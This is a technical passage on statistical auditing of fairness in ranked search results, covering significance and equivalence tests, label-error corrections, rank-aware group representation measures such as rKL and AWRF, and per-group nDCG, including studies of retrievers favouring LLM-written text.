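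Averaging over queries makes smaller deviations detectable. Suppose a system's lists average one more man than the random baseline across 62 independent queries with pools like the one above. The standard error of the average is $1.95/\sqrt{62}$, or about 0.25, so the deviation is about 4 standard errors and chance is a poor explanation. With 15 queries and pools of 400, the standard deviation is 2.00 and the standard error is 0.52, so the same deviation is about 2 standard errors, which is borderline.

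### When the queries are not independent

These figures assume that each query is a fresh test, but the same politicians write about many issues. If a retriever happens to like the style of a dozen prolific men, they will turn up in query after query, and the men's count will rise even though the retriever has no general preference for men. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the deviations on any two of $Q$ queries, the standard error becomes

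$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(Q-1)\rho}{Q}}$$

A correlation of just 0.05 doubles the standard error over 62 queries, from 0.25 to 0.50, so the deviation of one document falls from 4 standard errors to 2. Adding queries about the same authors helps little, because the standard error cannot fall below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$, or 0.44. A sounder test is to shuffle the gender labels among the authors many times, keeping the same label on all of an author's documents, and count how often the shuffled data show a deviation as large as the real one.

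Repeated or related queries cause the same problem. In the European audit, several browsers in each country sent the same query at the same moment and got nearly the same results. Damião and colleagues first tested every result as if it were independent, and found Google's excess for the radical right significant against all four benchmarks. They then averaged the copies of each query and tested whether the deviation held across queries. The excess was similar in size, at 15.2 points over news coverage, 22.9 over polls and 30.2 over the 2019 results, but only the excess over equal shares was still significant. For DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, the deviation was significant against every benchmark even in this stricter test, so the evidence against them is firmer than against Google.

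With 30 or more queries, the stricter test used a beta-binomial model, which allows the true share to vary from query to query. With fewer, the auditors randomly reversed the signs of the queries' deviations 9,999 times and checked how often the average was at least as large as the real one. This sign-reversal test has little power when there are few queries. Five queries allow only 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 6%. A non-significant result may then reflect the number of queries more than the search engine's behavior.

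Simulating the baseline with $m$ random draws per query, each from a different seed, adds noise that multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1+1/m}$. With one draw per query, the deviation over 62 queries falls from 4.0 to 2.9 standard errors, and the one over 15 queries from 1.9 to 1.4. The mean of a plain count is exactly $kp$, so it doesn't need to be simulated. For scores without a simple formula, a few hundred draws make the extra noise negligible.

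Testing many groups produces false alarms too. If a system has no skew, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which the auditors used, compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with 5% divided by $m$, the next with 5% divided by $m-1$, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Small groups need particular care because they are often missing by chance. A party with 10 of 210 relevant arguments is absent from 36% of random top 20s, so its absence from one list is weak evidence of skew.

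An average can also hide large deviations in opposite directions. Across the 25 Twitter queries, the ranking bias averages only −0.06, but it averages 0.20 if we ignore the signs. Gezici and colleagues recommend reporting both averages, since only the signed one shows which side benefits. They add that an unbiased engine would have a mean absolute bias of 0, but this holds only if the engine hits the target exactly on every query. Random draws of 20 from the pool of 210 miss their expected count by 1.5 documents on average, so a tester should compare a mean absolute deviation with 1.5, not zero.

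### Showing that nDCG has not changed

A significance test can support the claim that a system changed the group counts, but the claim that nDCG stayed the same needs a different test. A significance test with few queries will often miss a real difference in nDCG, yet many people conclude from a non-significant result that quality is unchanged.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that a change is too small to matter. The tester states a margin $\delta$, the largest change in nDCG that would not matter, and then tries to reject two hypotheses, that the true change is at most $-\delta$ and that it is at least $+\delta$. If one-sided tests reject both at the 5% level, the tester concludes that the change lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. At least one study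 of rerankers has used such tests.

Suppose a new reranker lowers nDCG@20 by 0.005 on average, the change varies between queries with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the margin is 0.02. Over 62 queries, the 90% interval runs from −0.016 to 0.006. This is inside the margin, so the tester can say that nDCG is practically unchanged. Over 15 queries, the interval runs from −0.028 to 0.018, so a loss larger than the margin remains possible. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference in either case.

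The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the results, and should explain what it means in practice. In the earlier example with 200 relevant arguments, one off-topic result at rank 20 lowered the score by 0.03. A margin of 0.02 is therefore too strict to allow one off-topic result at the bottom of every list, while a margin of 0.10 would allow three.

Claims that representation is unchanged also need an interval. If a system's lists average 0.5 more men than the random baseline over 15 queries with pools of 400, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 1.4 men. That is compatible with no skew and with a skew of more than one document per list.

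### Missing and wrong group labels

So far every document has had a correct group label. Often a classifier has to guess the author's group from a name or a text, and its mistakes don't cancel out. If it is right 90% of the time for both women and men, and women wrote 30% of the documents, the share it reports is

$$0.9\times0.30+0.1\times0.70=0.34$$

Four percentage points is 0.8 of a document in a top 20. If the tester compares the classifier's count with a target from accurate records, a perfectly proportional system appears to favour women. This false difference looks more significant as queries are added, reaching about 3 standard errors over 62 queries. If the same classifier labels both the pool and the list, its errors mostly shrink the deviation instead, so a true excess of one document is measured as 0.8.

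A tester who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of women whom the classifier labels as women, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of men whom it labels as women. Then

$$\text{corrected share}=\frac{\text{reported share}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}=\frac{0.34-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=0.30$$

The correction can give impossible values for a single short list. If the classifier labels one result in 20 as a woman's, the corrected share is −6%. The correction works better on averages over many queries.

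Error rates measured on one set of documents may not hold for another. Kulshrestha and colleagues' method for inferring political leaning was right for 98% of Republican senators and 86% of Democratic senators. Among ordinary users who stated their politics in their profiles, it was right for 83% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats. Correcting the figures for ordinary users with the senators' error rates would have made them less accurate.

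Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025) address this difficulty in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*. They point out that documents retrieved for a query differ from the mostly irrelevant ones used to train and check a classifier. They therefore set aside a collection of documents with known labels and run the same query on it with the same search engine. The retrieved documents resemble the real results, so they show how the classifier behaves on that query. Their best version, KDEy, uses the probabilities that the classifier assigns to each group, not just its final guesses. It looks for the mix of groups that would best reproduce the probabilities seen in the real results.

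The test used 97 queries to a collection of 6.5 million Wikipedia articles, with 10,000 labelled articles set aside. The table shows the average error in estimating rKL, a rank-weighted distance between the groups' shares in the list and their target shares.

| Attribute | Counting the classifier's guesses | KDEy |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic location | 0.212 | 0.132 |
| Gender | 0.068 | 0.037 |
| Age of topic | 0.173 | 0.129 |

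Correction doesn't always help. A simpler version of the correction had an error of 0.285 for the age of the topic, worse than plain counting. The tests used lists of 50 to 1,000 results, and KDEy estimated the groups' shares less accurately for shorter lists, so its estimates would probably be even less accurate for a top 20. The method gives no confidence intervals, so a tester cannot tell from the estimate alone whether a deviation of one document is larger than the estimate's error.

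Documents without a group label can safely be left out only if labels are equally likely to be missing in every group. If a list has 14 men and 6 women, and two of the women have not stated their gender, leaving those two out raises the men's share from 70% to 78%. It is more cautious to report the lowest and highest possible shares. With 12 men, 5 women and 3 authors of unknown gender, women's share is between 25% and 40%, so if the baseline is 30%, the list may have too few women or too many.

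## Measures of how groups are represented in a ranked list

A deviation of −6 women is easy to read, but it ignores rank order and covers one group at a time. Researchers have proposed measures that take rank into account or combine several groups into one number. These measures can disagree even about the three lists from the earlier nDCG example:

- **Women first:** 6 women at ranks 1 to 6, then 14 men.
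- **Women last:** 14 men, then 6 women at ranks 15 to 20.
- **All men:** 20 men.

The target is again the gender split of the 200 relevant arguments, 70% by men and 30% by women. None of the measures applied to these lists uses relevance, so a tester also needs a quality score such as nDCG.

### Measures of the set of 20

If a group has $n_G$ documents in the top $k$ and a target share of $p_G$, its representation deviation is $n_G-kp_G$ and its difference in shares is $n_G/k-p_G$. For women in the all-male list, these are −6 documents and −30 percentage points.

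Skew is a ratio instead of a difference. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, defined it for LinkedIn's recruiter search as

$$\mathrm{Skew}_G@k=\ln\frac{n_G/k}{p_G}$$

A group with half its target share has a skew of −0.69, and a group with twice its target share has +0.69. (The paper's example of a halved share gives −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm.) Losing one document lowers a small group's skew more than a large group's. If a party should have two documents and has one, its skew is −0.69, but if men should have 14 and have 13, theirs is −0.07.

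Each group has its own skew, so Geyik and colleagues also report the lowest and highest values. They call these MinSkew and MaxSkew.

### Measures of successive prefixes

A prefix is the first $i$ results of a list. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, compare group shares with a target in the top 10, the top 20 and so on. They give the earlier prefixes more weight, using a logarithmic discount inspired by nDCG. Their simplest measure is normalised discounted difference (rND):

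$$\mathrm{rND}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=10,20,\ldots}\frac{1}{\log_2 i}\left|\frac{n_G(i)}{i}-p_G\right|$$

Here $n_G(i)$ is the group's count in the first $i$ results, and $Z$ is the largest value the sum can take, so the score runs from 0 (best) to 1.

In the women-first list, women have 60% of the top 10, which is 30 percentage points above the target. In the women-last list, they have none of the top 10, which is 30 points below. Both lists match the target at rank 20. Because rND takes the absolute value of each difference, both lists have a sum of 0.30 / log₂ 10, or 0.090. A list of 20 women has the highest possible sum for a list of that length, 0.373. Dividing by this maximum gives both lists a score of 0.24.

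For rKL, Yang and Stoyanovich replace the absolute difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of shares is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_G P_G\log_2\frac{P_G}{Q_G}$$

$P$ holds the group shares in the prefix and $Q$ the target shares. Base-2 logarithms give the divergence in bits. The women-first top 10 has a divergence of 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.7) = 0.28 bits, and the women-last top 10 has log₂(1/0.7) = 0.51 bits. Unlike rND, rKL can handle more than two groups, so it suits parties or age bands. The Swiss task reports it as klDiv.

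Geyik and colleagues use a closely related measure, NDKL. It computes the divergence after every rank, uses natural logarithms, and divides by the sum of the rank weights instead of by the largest possible score.

### Measures of exposure

Attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF) skips the prefixes and adds up the attention each group receives over the whole list. The idea comes from Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*. If $w_i$ is the attention a reader gives to rank $i$, group $G$'s share of exposure is

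$$e_G=\frac{\sum_{i\in G}w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i}$$

With nDCG's weights, women's share of exposure in the three lists is 47%, 20% and 0%, as calculated earlier. Subtracting the 30% target gives signed exposure gaps of +17, −10 and −30 percentage points.

Sapiezynski and colleagues built a statistical test on this quantity. It asks whether any plausible pattern of attention would bring the list close enough to the target. Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, turned it into a score, named it AWRF and left the choice of distance open. Experiments with data from the TREC Fair Ranking Track, a series of shared tasks, now usually report one minus the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, as *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) does:

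$$\mathrm{AWRF}=1-\left[\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(e\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)\right],\qquad m=\tfrac12(e+p)$$

A score of 1 means that exposure matches the target exactly. For the all-male list, $m$ is 15% women and 85% men, and the two divergences are 0.234 and 0.104 bits, so AWRF is 0.83.

### The three lists compared

| Measure | Best value | Women first | Women last | All men |
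|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation deviation (women) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Difference in shares (women) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −30 points |
| Skew (women) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| Skew (men) | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.36 |
| rND, prefixes of 10 and 20 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| rKL, prefixes of 10 and 20 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| NDKL, every prefix | 0 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Exposure gap (women) | 0 | +17 points | −10 points | −30 points |
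| AWRF | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

The measures in the first four rows depend only on which 20 documents are in the list, so they give the women-first and women-last lists the same score. The other measures depend on the order of the documents, but rND does not show whether women are at the top or the bottom.

rKL and NDKL both use KL divergence, yet they rank the lists differently. With prefixes of 10 and 20, women last is worse than women first. With every prefix, women first is more than twice as bad as women last, and it is even worse than having no women at all. In the women-first list, each of the first six prefixes is 100% women, and those prefixes carry 47% of the total weight. With cutoffs at 10 and 20, rKL never looks at them.

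An rKL score is hard to interpret without its cutoffs. Jaenich and colleagues used cutoffs of 50, 100, 500 and 1,000, so their scores contain no separate term for the top 20. *Evaluating Fairness in Argument Retrieval* (2021) used every rank as a cutoff.

### Why the scores can mislead

**KL divergence penalizes excluding a minority less than filling the list with it**, although exclusion may do more harm. If the minority's target share is 20%, leaving it out gives a divergence of log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits, while filling the list with it gives log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32 bits. The penalties differ because KL divergence reflects how surprising a list would be if chance had produced it. In 20 random draws from a very large pool, the probability of getting no minority documents is 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%, and the probability of getting only minority documents is 0.2²⁰, about 1 in 100 trillion.

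**Small prefixes are noisy.** The first result is by either a woman or a man, so no list can match a 70/30 target at rank 1. Random draws of 20 from the pool of 200 have an average NDKL of about 0.17, and about half of that comes from rank 1. This makes 0.17 a better baseline than zero for the women-last score of 0.30. Prefixes of 10 are steadier, but the number of women in a random top 10 still has a standard deviation of 1.4 around its mean of 3.

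**A missing group has a skew of minus infinity**, and one such list makes the average over all queries infinite too. Adding a small constant to the counts avoids this, but the result then depends on the constant. Adding half a document to each group's count gives women a skew of −2.5 in the all-male list, and adding a whole document gives −1.9.

Yang and Stoyanovich's third measure, rRD, gives a top 10 of only women the same score as a top 10 of only men. It compares the ratio of women to men in each prefix with the target ratio, here 30/70 or 0.43. A top 10 with nine women and one man has a ratio of 9, which is 8.57 from the target. With ten women the ratio is undefined, and the paper sets it to 0, the same as for ten men and only 0.43 from the target. Yang and Stoyanovich advise using rRD only when the protected group, the one thought to be at risk of discrimination, is a minority and the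 ranking doesn't favour it.

**The normaliser changes the scale.** Yang and Stoyanovich ranked whole populations, so they took both the target and $Z$ from the ranking's own make-up. If a tester does this with a top 20, the women-first and women-last lists both get an rND of 1.00, the worst possible score, because no other order of 14 men and 6 women is further from the target. The all-male list matches its own make-up perfectly, so its score becomes 0/0, which is undefined. With $Z$ taken over all possible lists, the women-first and women-last lists score 0.24. A top 20 therefore needs a target from outside the list and a normaliser based on that target.

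rND and rKL values cannot be compared directly, even when both measures use the same normalising rule. When Yang and Stoyanovich ranked criminal defendants by prior arrests and compared racial groups, rND was 0.23 and rKL was 0.04.

**The choice of distance also changes the scale.** An AWRF of 0.83 seems high for a list that leaves out 30% of the pool. Replacing the JS divergence with its square root, the JS distance, which is also a common choice, would lower the same list's score to 0.59.

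### How the attention model can reverse the result

Exposure measures depend on an assumption about where readers look. Sapiezynski and colleagues argue that the logarithmic discount reduces attention too slowly down the list. In a list of 100 results, it assigns more attention to the last eight combined than to the first result. In a top 20, it assigns the first result 14% of the attention, whereas they cite an estimate that the first Google result receives about 30% of clicks.

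Some exposure measures replace the logarithmic discount with a geometric model, in which the reader has the same chance of stopping after each result. Suppose a list has one woman, at rank 1, followed by 19 men, and the target is 30% women. Under the logarithmic discount she receives 14% of the exposure, so women are under-represented. Under a geometric model with a 50% chance of stopping after each result, she receives 50%, so women are over-represented. The choice of model doesn't affect the count, which is five women short of the six needed to meet the target.

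The same reversal occurs in real search results. For the query "medicare reform", Sapiezynski and colleagues found a page of results almost entirely from sources popular with Democrats, but the top result came from a strongly conservative outlet. The page leaned liberal if readers looked at many results and conservative if they mostly looked at the first. A tester without attention data can report the exposure gap under both a flat and a steep attention model. If the gap changes sign between the two models, the tester can't tell which group benefits from the order.

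Exposure measures also treat attention as a benefit to the people who receive it. *What's in a Query* (2025) points out that this is wrong for queries with negative connotations. In a search for politicians who have broken promises, for example, extra exposure for one party does not benefit that party.

### Thirteen properties of a good measure

*Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) proposes 13 properties that a measure might need and checks 11 measures against them, using proofs and simulated rankings. The table covers six of these measures. Exposure difference is the protected group's exposure per group member in the pool, minus the same figure for the other group. Pairwise parity compares how often each group's document ranks higher, across all pairs with one document from each group.

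| Property | rND, rRD, rKL, AWRF | Exposure difference | Pairwise parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shows which group is worse off | no | yes | yes |
| 2. Has a fixed minimum and maximum | yes | yes | yes |
| 3. Improves for the protected group when its document moves above an equally relevant one | no | yes | yes |
| 4. Responds more to swaps near the top | no | yes | no |
| 5. Rewards ordering by relevance within a group | n/a | n/a | n/a |
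| 6. Ignores rescaling of relevance scores | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| 7. Gives random rankings the ideal score on average | no | yes | yes |
| 8. Has the same extremes for any list length | no | no | yes |
| 9. Has the same extremes for any group sizes | no | no | yes |
| 10. Penalises both groups equally at the extremes | no | no | yes |
| 11. In short lists, prefers one protected document at the top to many at the bottom | no | yes | n/a |
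| 12. In long lists, prefers the many | no | yes | n/a |
| 13. Falls when a document from the other group joins the end | no | yes | n/a |

The four best-known measures have only one of the 13 properties, but some of these failures have a common cause. Any measure whose ideal value is also its maximum fails properties 1 and 7. It can't show the direction of a bias because no score can be above the ideal, and random departures from the ideal can only lower its average. Some failures are also tiny. In the counterexample for AWRF and property 4, two swaps change the score by 0.000015 and 0.000086.

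The failure of property 10 matters more in practice. Schumacher and colleagues found that most of the measures score a ranking closer to ideal when it puts the minority last than when it puts the majority last. They warn that discrimination against a very small group can therefore go unnoticed. For example, if a party wrote 5% of the relevant arguments and a system never shows any of them, AWRF is 0.97 on every query, about the same as for the women-first list. A signed deviation would be −1 document on every query, and the tests in the previous section could detect this shortfall.

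Pairwise parity has the most appealing set of properties for a full ranking, but it doesn't apply when a system returns only 20 of several hundred documents. Exposure difference does apply, and for a fixed pool and list length it is just the signed exposure gap multiplied by a constant:

$$\text{exposure difference}=\frac{\sum_i w_i}{N}\cdot\frac{e_G-p_G}{p_G(1-p_G)}$$

$N$ is the size of the pool. The three lists have exposure differences of +0.028, −0.016 and −0.050. The gaps of +17, −10 and −30 points put the lists in the same order and are easier to understand, so they are better for reporting results on a top 20.

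### Do the measures agree on real systems?

Raj and Ekstrand applied several measures to four book-recommendation algorithms and to 42 sets of results that research teams had submitted to the TREC Fair Ranking Track. They ranked the systems by each measure and compared the rankings. The measures showed no clear consensus, and those that agreed in one experiment often disagreed in another. The two that agreed most consistently were expected exposure loss, which compares the exposure documents get with what they would get if the system shuffled equally relevant ones, and AWRF with an equal target.

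Some disagreement is expected because the measures have different goals. Several include relevance, while AWRF does not. Two of the four experiments were also very small, with four and five systems. Four systems form only six pairs, so reversing the order of one pair lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.67. The results are good evidence that the choice of measure can change which system looks fairest, but weak evidence about which measures agree in general.

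Raj and Ekstrand left rND, rRD and rKL out of their experiment because missing group labels and edge cases caused too many failures. For example, if fewer than ten documents in a list have a known group, the measures with a first cutoff at 10 score the list as perfectly fair. For single rankings, they recommend AWRF because it allows several groups, uncertain membership and a choice of target and attention model. Schumacher and colleagues criticise AWRF mainly for not showing which groups gain or lose. The two assessments are compatible, since AWRF can summarise many groups in one number and the signed gaps show the direction for each group.

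*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) tested whether measures of fairness between individual users could replace measures of fairness between groups of users. None of the individual-user measures ranked recommender systems consistently enough to do so.

A second measure is especially useful when a system has been tuned on the first. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) rechecked a method for predicting connections in a network. The method's published fairness results used NDKL, but the method chooses its results by minimising KL divergence, so a good NDKL score was partly due to its design. The paper used AWRF for the recheck because it also responds to rank but combines exposure differently.

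### Overlapping groups

Suppose women wrote 30% of the relevant arguments and people over 65 wrote 20%, with the same age mix among women and men. Women over 65 then wrote 6%. A top 20 with 6 arguments by younger women, 10 by younger men and 4 by men over 65 matches both the 30% and 20% shares. But it has none by women over 65, while a random draw of 20 relevant arguments would include 1.2 on average.

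Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, designed a measure (MPR) to find such gaps. It searches a collection of group definitions $\mathcal{C}$ for the one with the largest deviation:

$$\mathrm{MPR}=\sup_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\left|\frac1k\sum_{x\in\text{top }k}c(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[c(x)]\right|$$

If $c(x)$ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the first term is the group's share of the list and the second is its share of a reference population. Here, sup means the largest value. For the list above, MPR is 0 if $\mathcal{C}$ contains only gender and age separately, and 0.06 if it also contains their combinations. Oesterling and colleagues often code membership as −1 and +1, which doubles MPR. Like a plain count, MPR ignores relevance and rank order.

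Researchers searched a database of face images for ten occupations and took the 50 closest matches for each. Indian people made up 24% of the results, above the equal target of 20% for each of five racial categories. But Indian men made up 21.2% of the results and Indian women only 2.8%. Checking race alone would not have shown the shortage of Indian women.

Measuring more groups adds noise. The share of a 6% group in a random top 20 has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the 6-point gap in the example is unremarkable. Because MPR is the largest gap, it tends to rise as the tester adds groups, even for random lists. A tester can allow for this by calculating MPR on many random draws with the same group definitions and comparing the system's MPR with those values. Pooling many queries also helps, as long as the tester averages each group's signed gap across queries before taking the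 largest.

### Groups inferred from words

Some studies have no information about authors and classify documents by their words instead. A document with "she" and "daughter" counts towards women, and one with "he" and "son" towards men. A common score of this kind is NFaiRR. It gives each document a neutrality score

$$\omega(d)=1-\sum_G\left|s_G(d)-\tfrac12\right|$$

where $s_G(d)$ is the share of the document's gendered words that belong to group $G$. A document with three female words and one male word scores 0.5, and one with few or no gendered words scores 1. NFaiRR adds up these scores with a rank discount and divides by the best total that documents from a background collection could achieve.

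Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations*, identified a basic fault in NFaiRR. It rewards balance within each document, while group representation concerns balance across the list. If half the documents in a list contain only female words and half contain only male words, every document has a neutrality of 0, so the list also scores 0, the same as a list with only male words.

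Their alternative, TExFAIR, adapts AWRF to words. It divides the number of a group's words in each document by the document's length, applies the rank discount and adds up the results. If $E_G$ is group $G$'s share of the total, then

$$\mathrm{TExFAIR}=1-B\sum_G\left|E_G-\tfrac12\right|$$

$B$ is the rank-weighted fraction of results with at least one gendered word, so that a single gendered document doesn't determine the score of a mostly neutral list. Suppose a list has two documents of equal length, the first with only female words and the second with the same number of male words. The rank weights of 1 and 0.63 give women 61% of the exposure and men 39%. TExFAIR is 0.77 and NFaiRR is 0. If both documents had only male words, both scores would be 0.

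On two sets of queries and 11 rankers, the correlation between the two scores across queries was only 0.34 to 0.55, so they measure different things. The experiment included no readers, so it does not show which score better matches readers' judgements.

Abolghasemi and colleagues also swapped gendered words in the documents, such as "he" for "she", and measured how much the top 10 changed. BM25, a keyword-matching method, had the lowest TExFAIR of all the rankers on both query sets, but its results changed slightly less after the swap than those of the three neural rerankers. So a ranker can return an unbalanced list without responding much to gendered words, for example because the documents that match the query are already unbalanced.

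Word-based scores, like counts of the people in pictures, don't show who made the documents, and an argument about the retirement age may contain no gendered words.

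## nDCG calculated separately for each group

Researchers calculate nDCG separately for each group in two ways, which measure different things. Author-group nDCG counts only one group's documents as relevant, so the same result list gets one score for documents by women and another for documents by men. Searcher-group nDCG keeps all the relevance labels and averages the ordinary nDCG score over the queries that one group of people typed.

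### Author-group nDCG as a share of attention

For an author group $G$, only that group's relevant documents earn credit:

$$\mathrm{nDCG}_G\text{@}k=\frac{\sum_{i\in G}rel_i\,w_i}{\mathrm{IDCG}_G\text{@}k}$$

The ideal score $\mathrm{IDCG}_G$ is the score of a list with as many of the group's relevant documents as will fit. If the group has at least 20 relevant documents, they fill the ideal top 20, which scores 7.04, the sum of all 20 weights.

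If all 20 results are also on topic, $rel_i$ is 1 everywhere and the numerator is just the sum of the weights at the group's ranks. The score is then that sum divided by the sum of all the weights, which is the group's share of discounted attention, $e_G$. For the issue with 60 relevant arguments by women and 140 by men, this gives:

| Women in the top 20 | Their ranks | Women's nDCG@20 |
|---|---|---|
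| 6 | 15 to 20 | 0.20 |
| 6 | random order | 0.30 on average |
| 6 | 1 to 6 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 13 to 20 | 0.28 |

A proportional list has six arguments by women, and the women's score is about 0.30. That score is higher in the list with four and lower in the list with eight. Adding a woman's argument without moving the others always raises the women's score, so the count and the score are linked, but neither can be used in place of the other.

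When every group has at least 20 relevant documents, the groups' scores add up to the list's ordinary nDCG. A perfect, proportional list therefore scores about 0.70 for men and 0.30 for women. Every argument in that list is relevant, and the gap only reflects that men wrote more of them, but a reader used to ordinary nDCG might conclude that the system handles women's arguments badly.

With off-topic results or small groups, the score has three factors:

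$$\mathrm{nDCG}_G=s_G\times\mathrm{nDCG}\times\frac{\mathrm{IDCG}}{\mathrm{IDCG}_G}$$

Here $s_G$ is the group's share of the whole list's credit. A low score can mean that the system shows few of the group's documents, ranks them low, or returns poor results for everyone.

### A test with human and machine authors

Studies of whether retrievers prefer text written by large language models (LLMs) often calculate nDCG separately for human and LLM text. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) merged human-written passages with Llama 2 rewrites of them. When scoring one source, they treated the other source's passages as irrelevant. Each human-written passage had one rewritten version, so both sources had the same number of relevant documents and the same ideal DCG.

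For a retriever called ANCE, on a set of scientific claims, nDCG@1 was 0.153 for human text and 0.247 for LLM text. At a cutoff of 1, this means that the first result was a relevant human-written passage for 15% of queries and a relevant LLM-written one for 25%. The first results of the other 60% affect neither score, and all of them could be human-written. (The paper summarises the gap as −47%. Its formula divides the difference by the sum of the two scores, which gives −24%. The published figure matches division by their average.)

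*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) criticises the method for this reason. In its example, human-written documents fill six of the ten places, including the first two, but those two have no relevance labels. LLM-written documents have a DCG of 0.93 and human-written ones 0.68, although the human-written ones receive 66% of the discounted attention. The paper proposes reporting the discounted share directly as NDSR, which is the same quantity as $e_G$.

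The DCG comparison may be misleading, depending on whether the unlabelled documents are relevant. If the first two are relevant, the LLM-written documents appear to have an advantage only because labels are missing. If they are off topic, the LLM-written documents did supply more of the useful results, and the discounted share counts irrelevant text in favour of human authors.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses the discounted share on 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. Seven of the retrievers, counting versions before and after further training separately, also appear in Xion and Nejdl's results for scientific claims and for Google users' questions. At a cutoff of 5, the same source scores higher on both nDCG and discounted share in 12 of these 14 comparisons. Both exceptions involve the released version of E5.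 On the Google questions, its nDCG was higher for LLM text (0.58 against 0.53), but its discounted share was 15 points higher for human text. The two papers may have used different releases of E5 and different passages, so the choice of measure may not explain the disagreement. The agreement in the other comparisons suggests that earlier findings about LLM text do not depend heavily on the choice of measure.

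### Groups with few relevant documents

Outside such matched collections, groups rarely have equal numbers of relevant documents. Suppose a small party wrote 5 of the 200 relevant arguments. Its ideal list has relevant documents only at ranks 1 to 5, so its ideal score is 2.95, compared with 7.04 when all 20 ranks hold relevant documents.

A random top 20 drawn from the 200 arguments gives the party 2.5% of the discounted attention on average, or a DCG of 0.176. Dividing by the party's ideal DCG of 2.95 gives an nDCG of 0.06, whereas dividing by the larger ideal of 7.04 would give 0.025. The smaller ideal makes the party's score 2.4 times its share of attention, so the party's 0.06 and the women's 0.30 are on different scales.

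The average also describes a typical list poorly. About 59% of randomly drawn lists contain none of the party's arguments and score 0, while a list with just one, at rank 1, scores 0.34.

### Subtracting a random baseline

One remedy is to subtract the score that the same group would get from a random draw. The expected score has a simple formula, so it needs no simulation:

$$b_G=\frac{p_G\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i}{\mathrm{IDCG}_G}$$

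$b_G$ is 0.30 for women, 0.70 for men and 0.06 for the small party. After $b_G$ is subtracted, random lists average zero for every group, and a positive result means the group did better than chance.

Subtracting the baseline still leaves the groups' scores in different units. At rank 10, one more of the party's arguments raises the party's score by 0.10, while one more by a woman raises the women's score by 0.04. The difference also combines the number of a group's documents with their ranks, so the six women at ranks 15 to 20 score 0.10 below their baseline even though their count is exactly proportional.

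Falk and colleagues compared each group's score with a random baseline in the Swiss task. Some queries named both a group and an issue, and only that group's arguments on the issue counted as relevant. They expected an unbiased system to deviate from the baseline by the same amount for every group, but this doesn't hold in general, as two hypothetical systems show.

One system ignores the group named in the query and returns the same proportional list each time, but off-topic results reduce its score by a fifth. The other always returns 20 relevant arguments by the requested group, whether men or women.

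| Score | Same list, a fifth of credit lost | Every request answered perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Raw nDCG | men 0.56, women 0.24 | men 1.00, women 1.00 |
| Minus the baseline | men −0.14, women −0.06 | men +0.30, women +0.70 |
| Divided by the baseline | men 0.80, women 0.80 | men 1.43, women 3.33 |
| Fraction of the possible gain | men −0.47, women −0.09 | men 1.00, women 1.00 |

Neither system favours a gender, but subtracting the baseline makes the first system look worse for men and the second look better for women. Dividing by the baseline treats men and women alike for the first system, and the ideal score cancels out. However, small groups get erratic values. For example, the small party would get 5.7 for a single argument at rank 1.

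The last row uses a formula from *AssayBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI models rank genes in laboratory screens. It divides the gain over chance by the largest gain possible:

$$\frac{\mathrm{nDCG}_G-b_G}{1-b_G}$$

*AssayBench* also replaces negative values with zero, which is reasonable when testing whether a model beats chance. It would hide any shortfall for a group, because women would score zero both in the list that puts them last and in the list that leaves them out.

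None of the adjustments works for both systems. When every group's score comes from one list, the group's count and exposure gap are easier to interpret. When the query names a group, a tester can report the raw score alongside the random baseline to show how well the system follows the request.

### What equal scores for searchers leave open

Calculating nDCG separately for each group of searchers can show that a search engine serves some groups poorly, such as people who write their queries in African American Language. It does not show who wrote the documents, because the results for women and for men can both score 1.00 even when men wrote every document.

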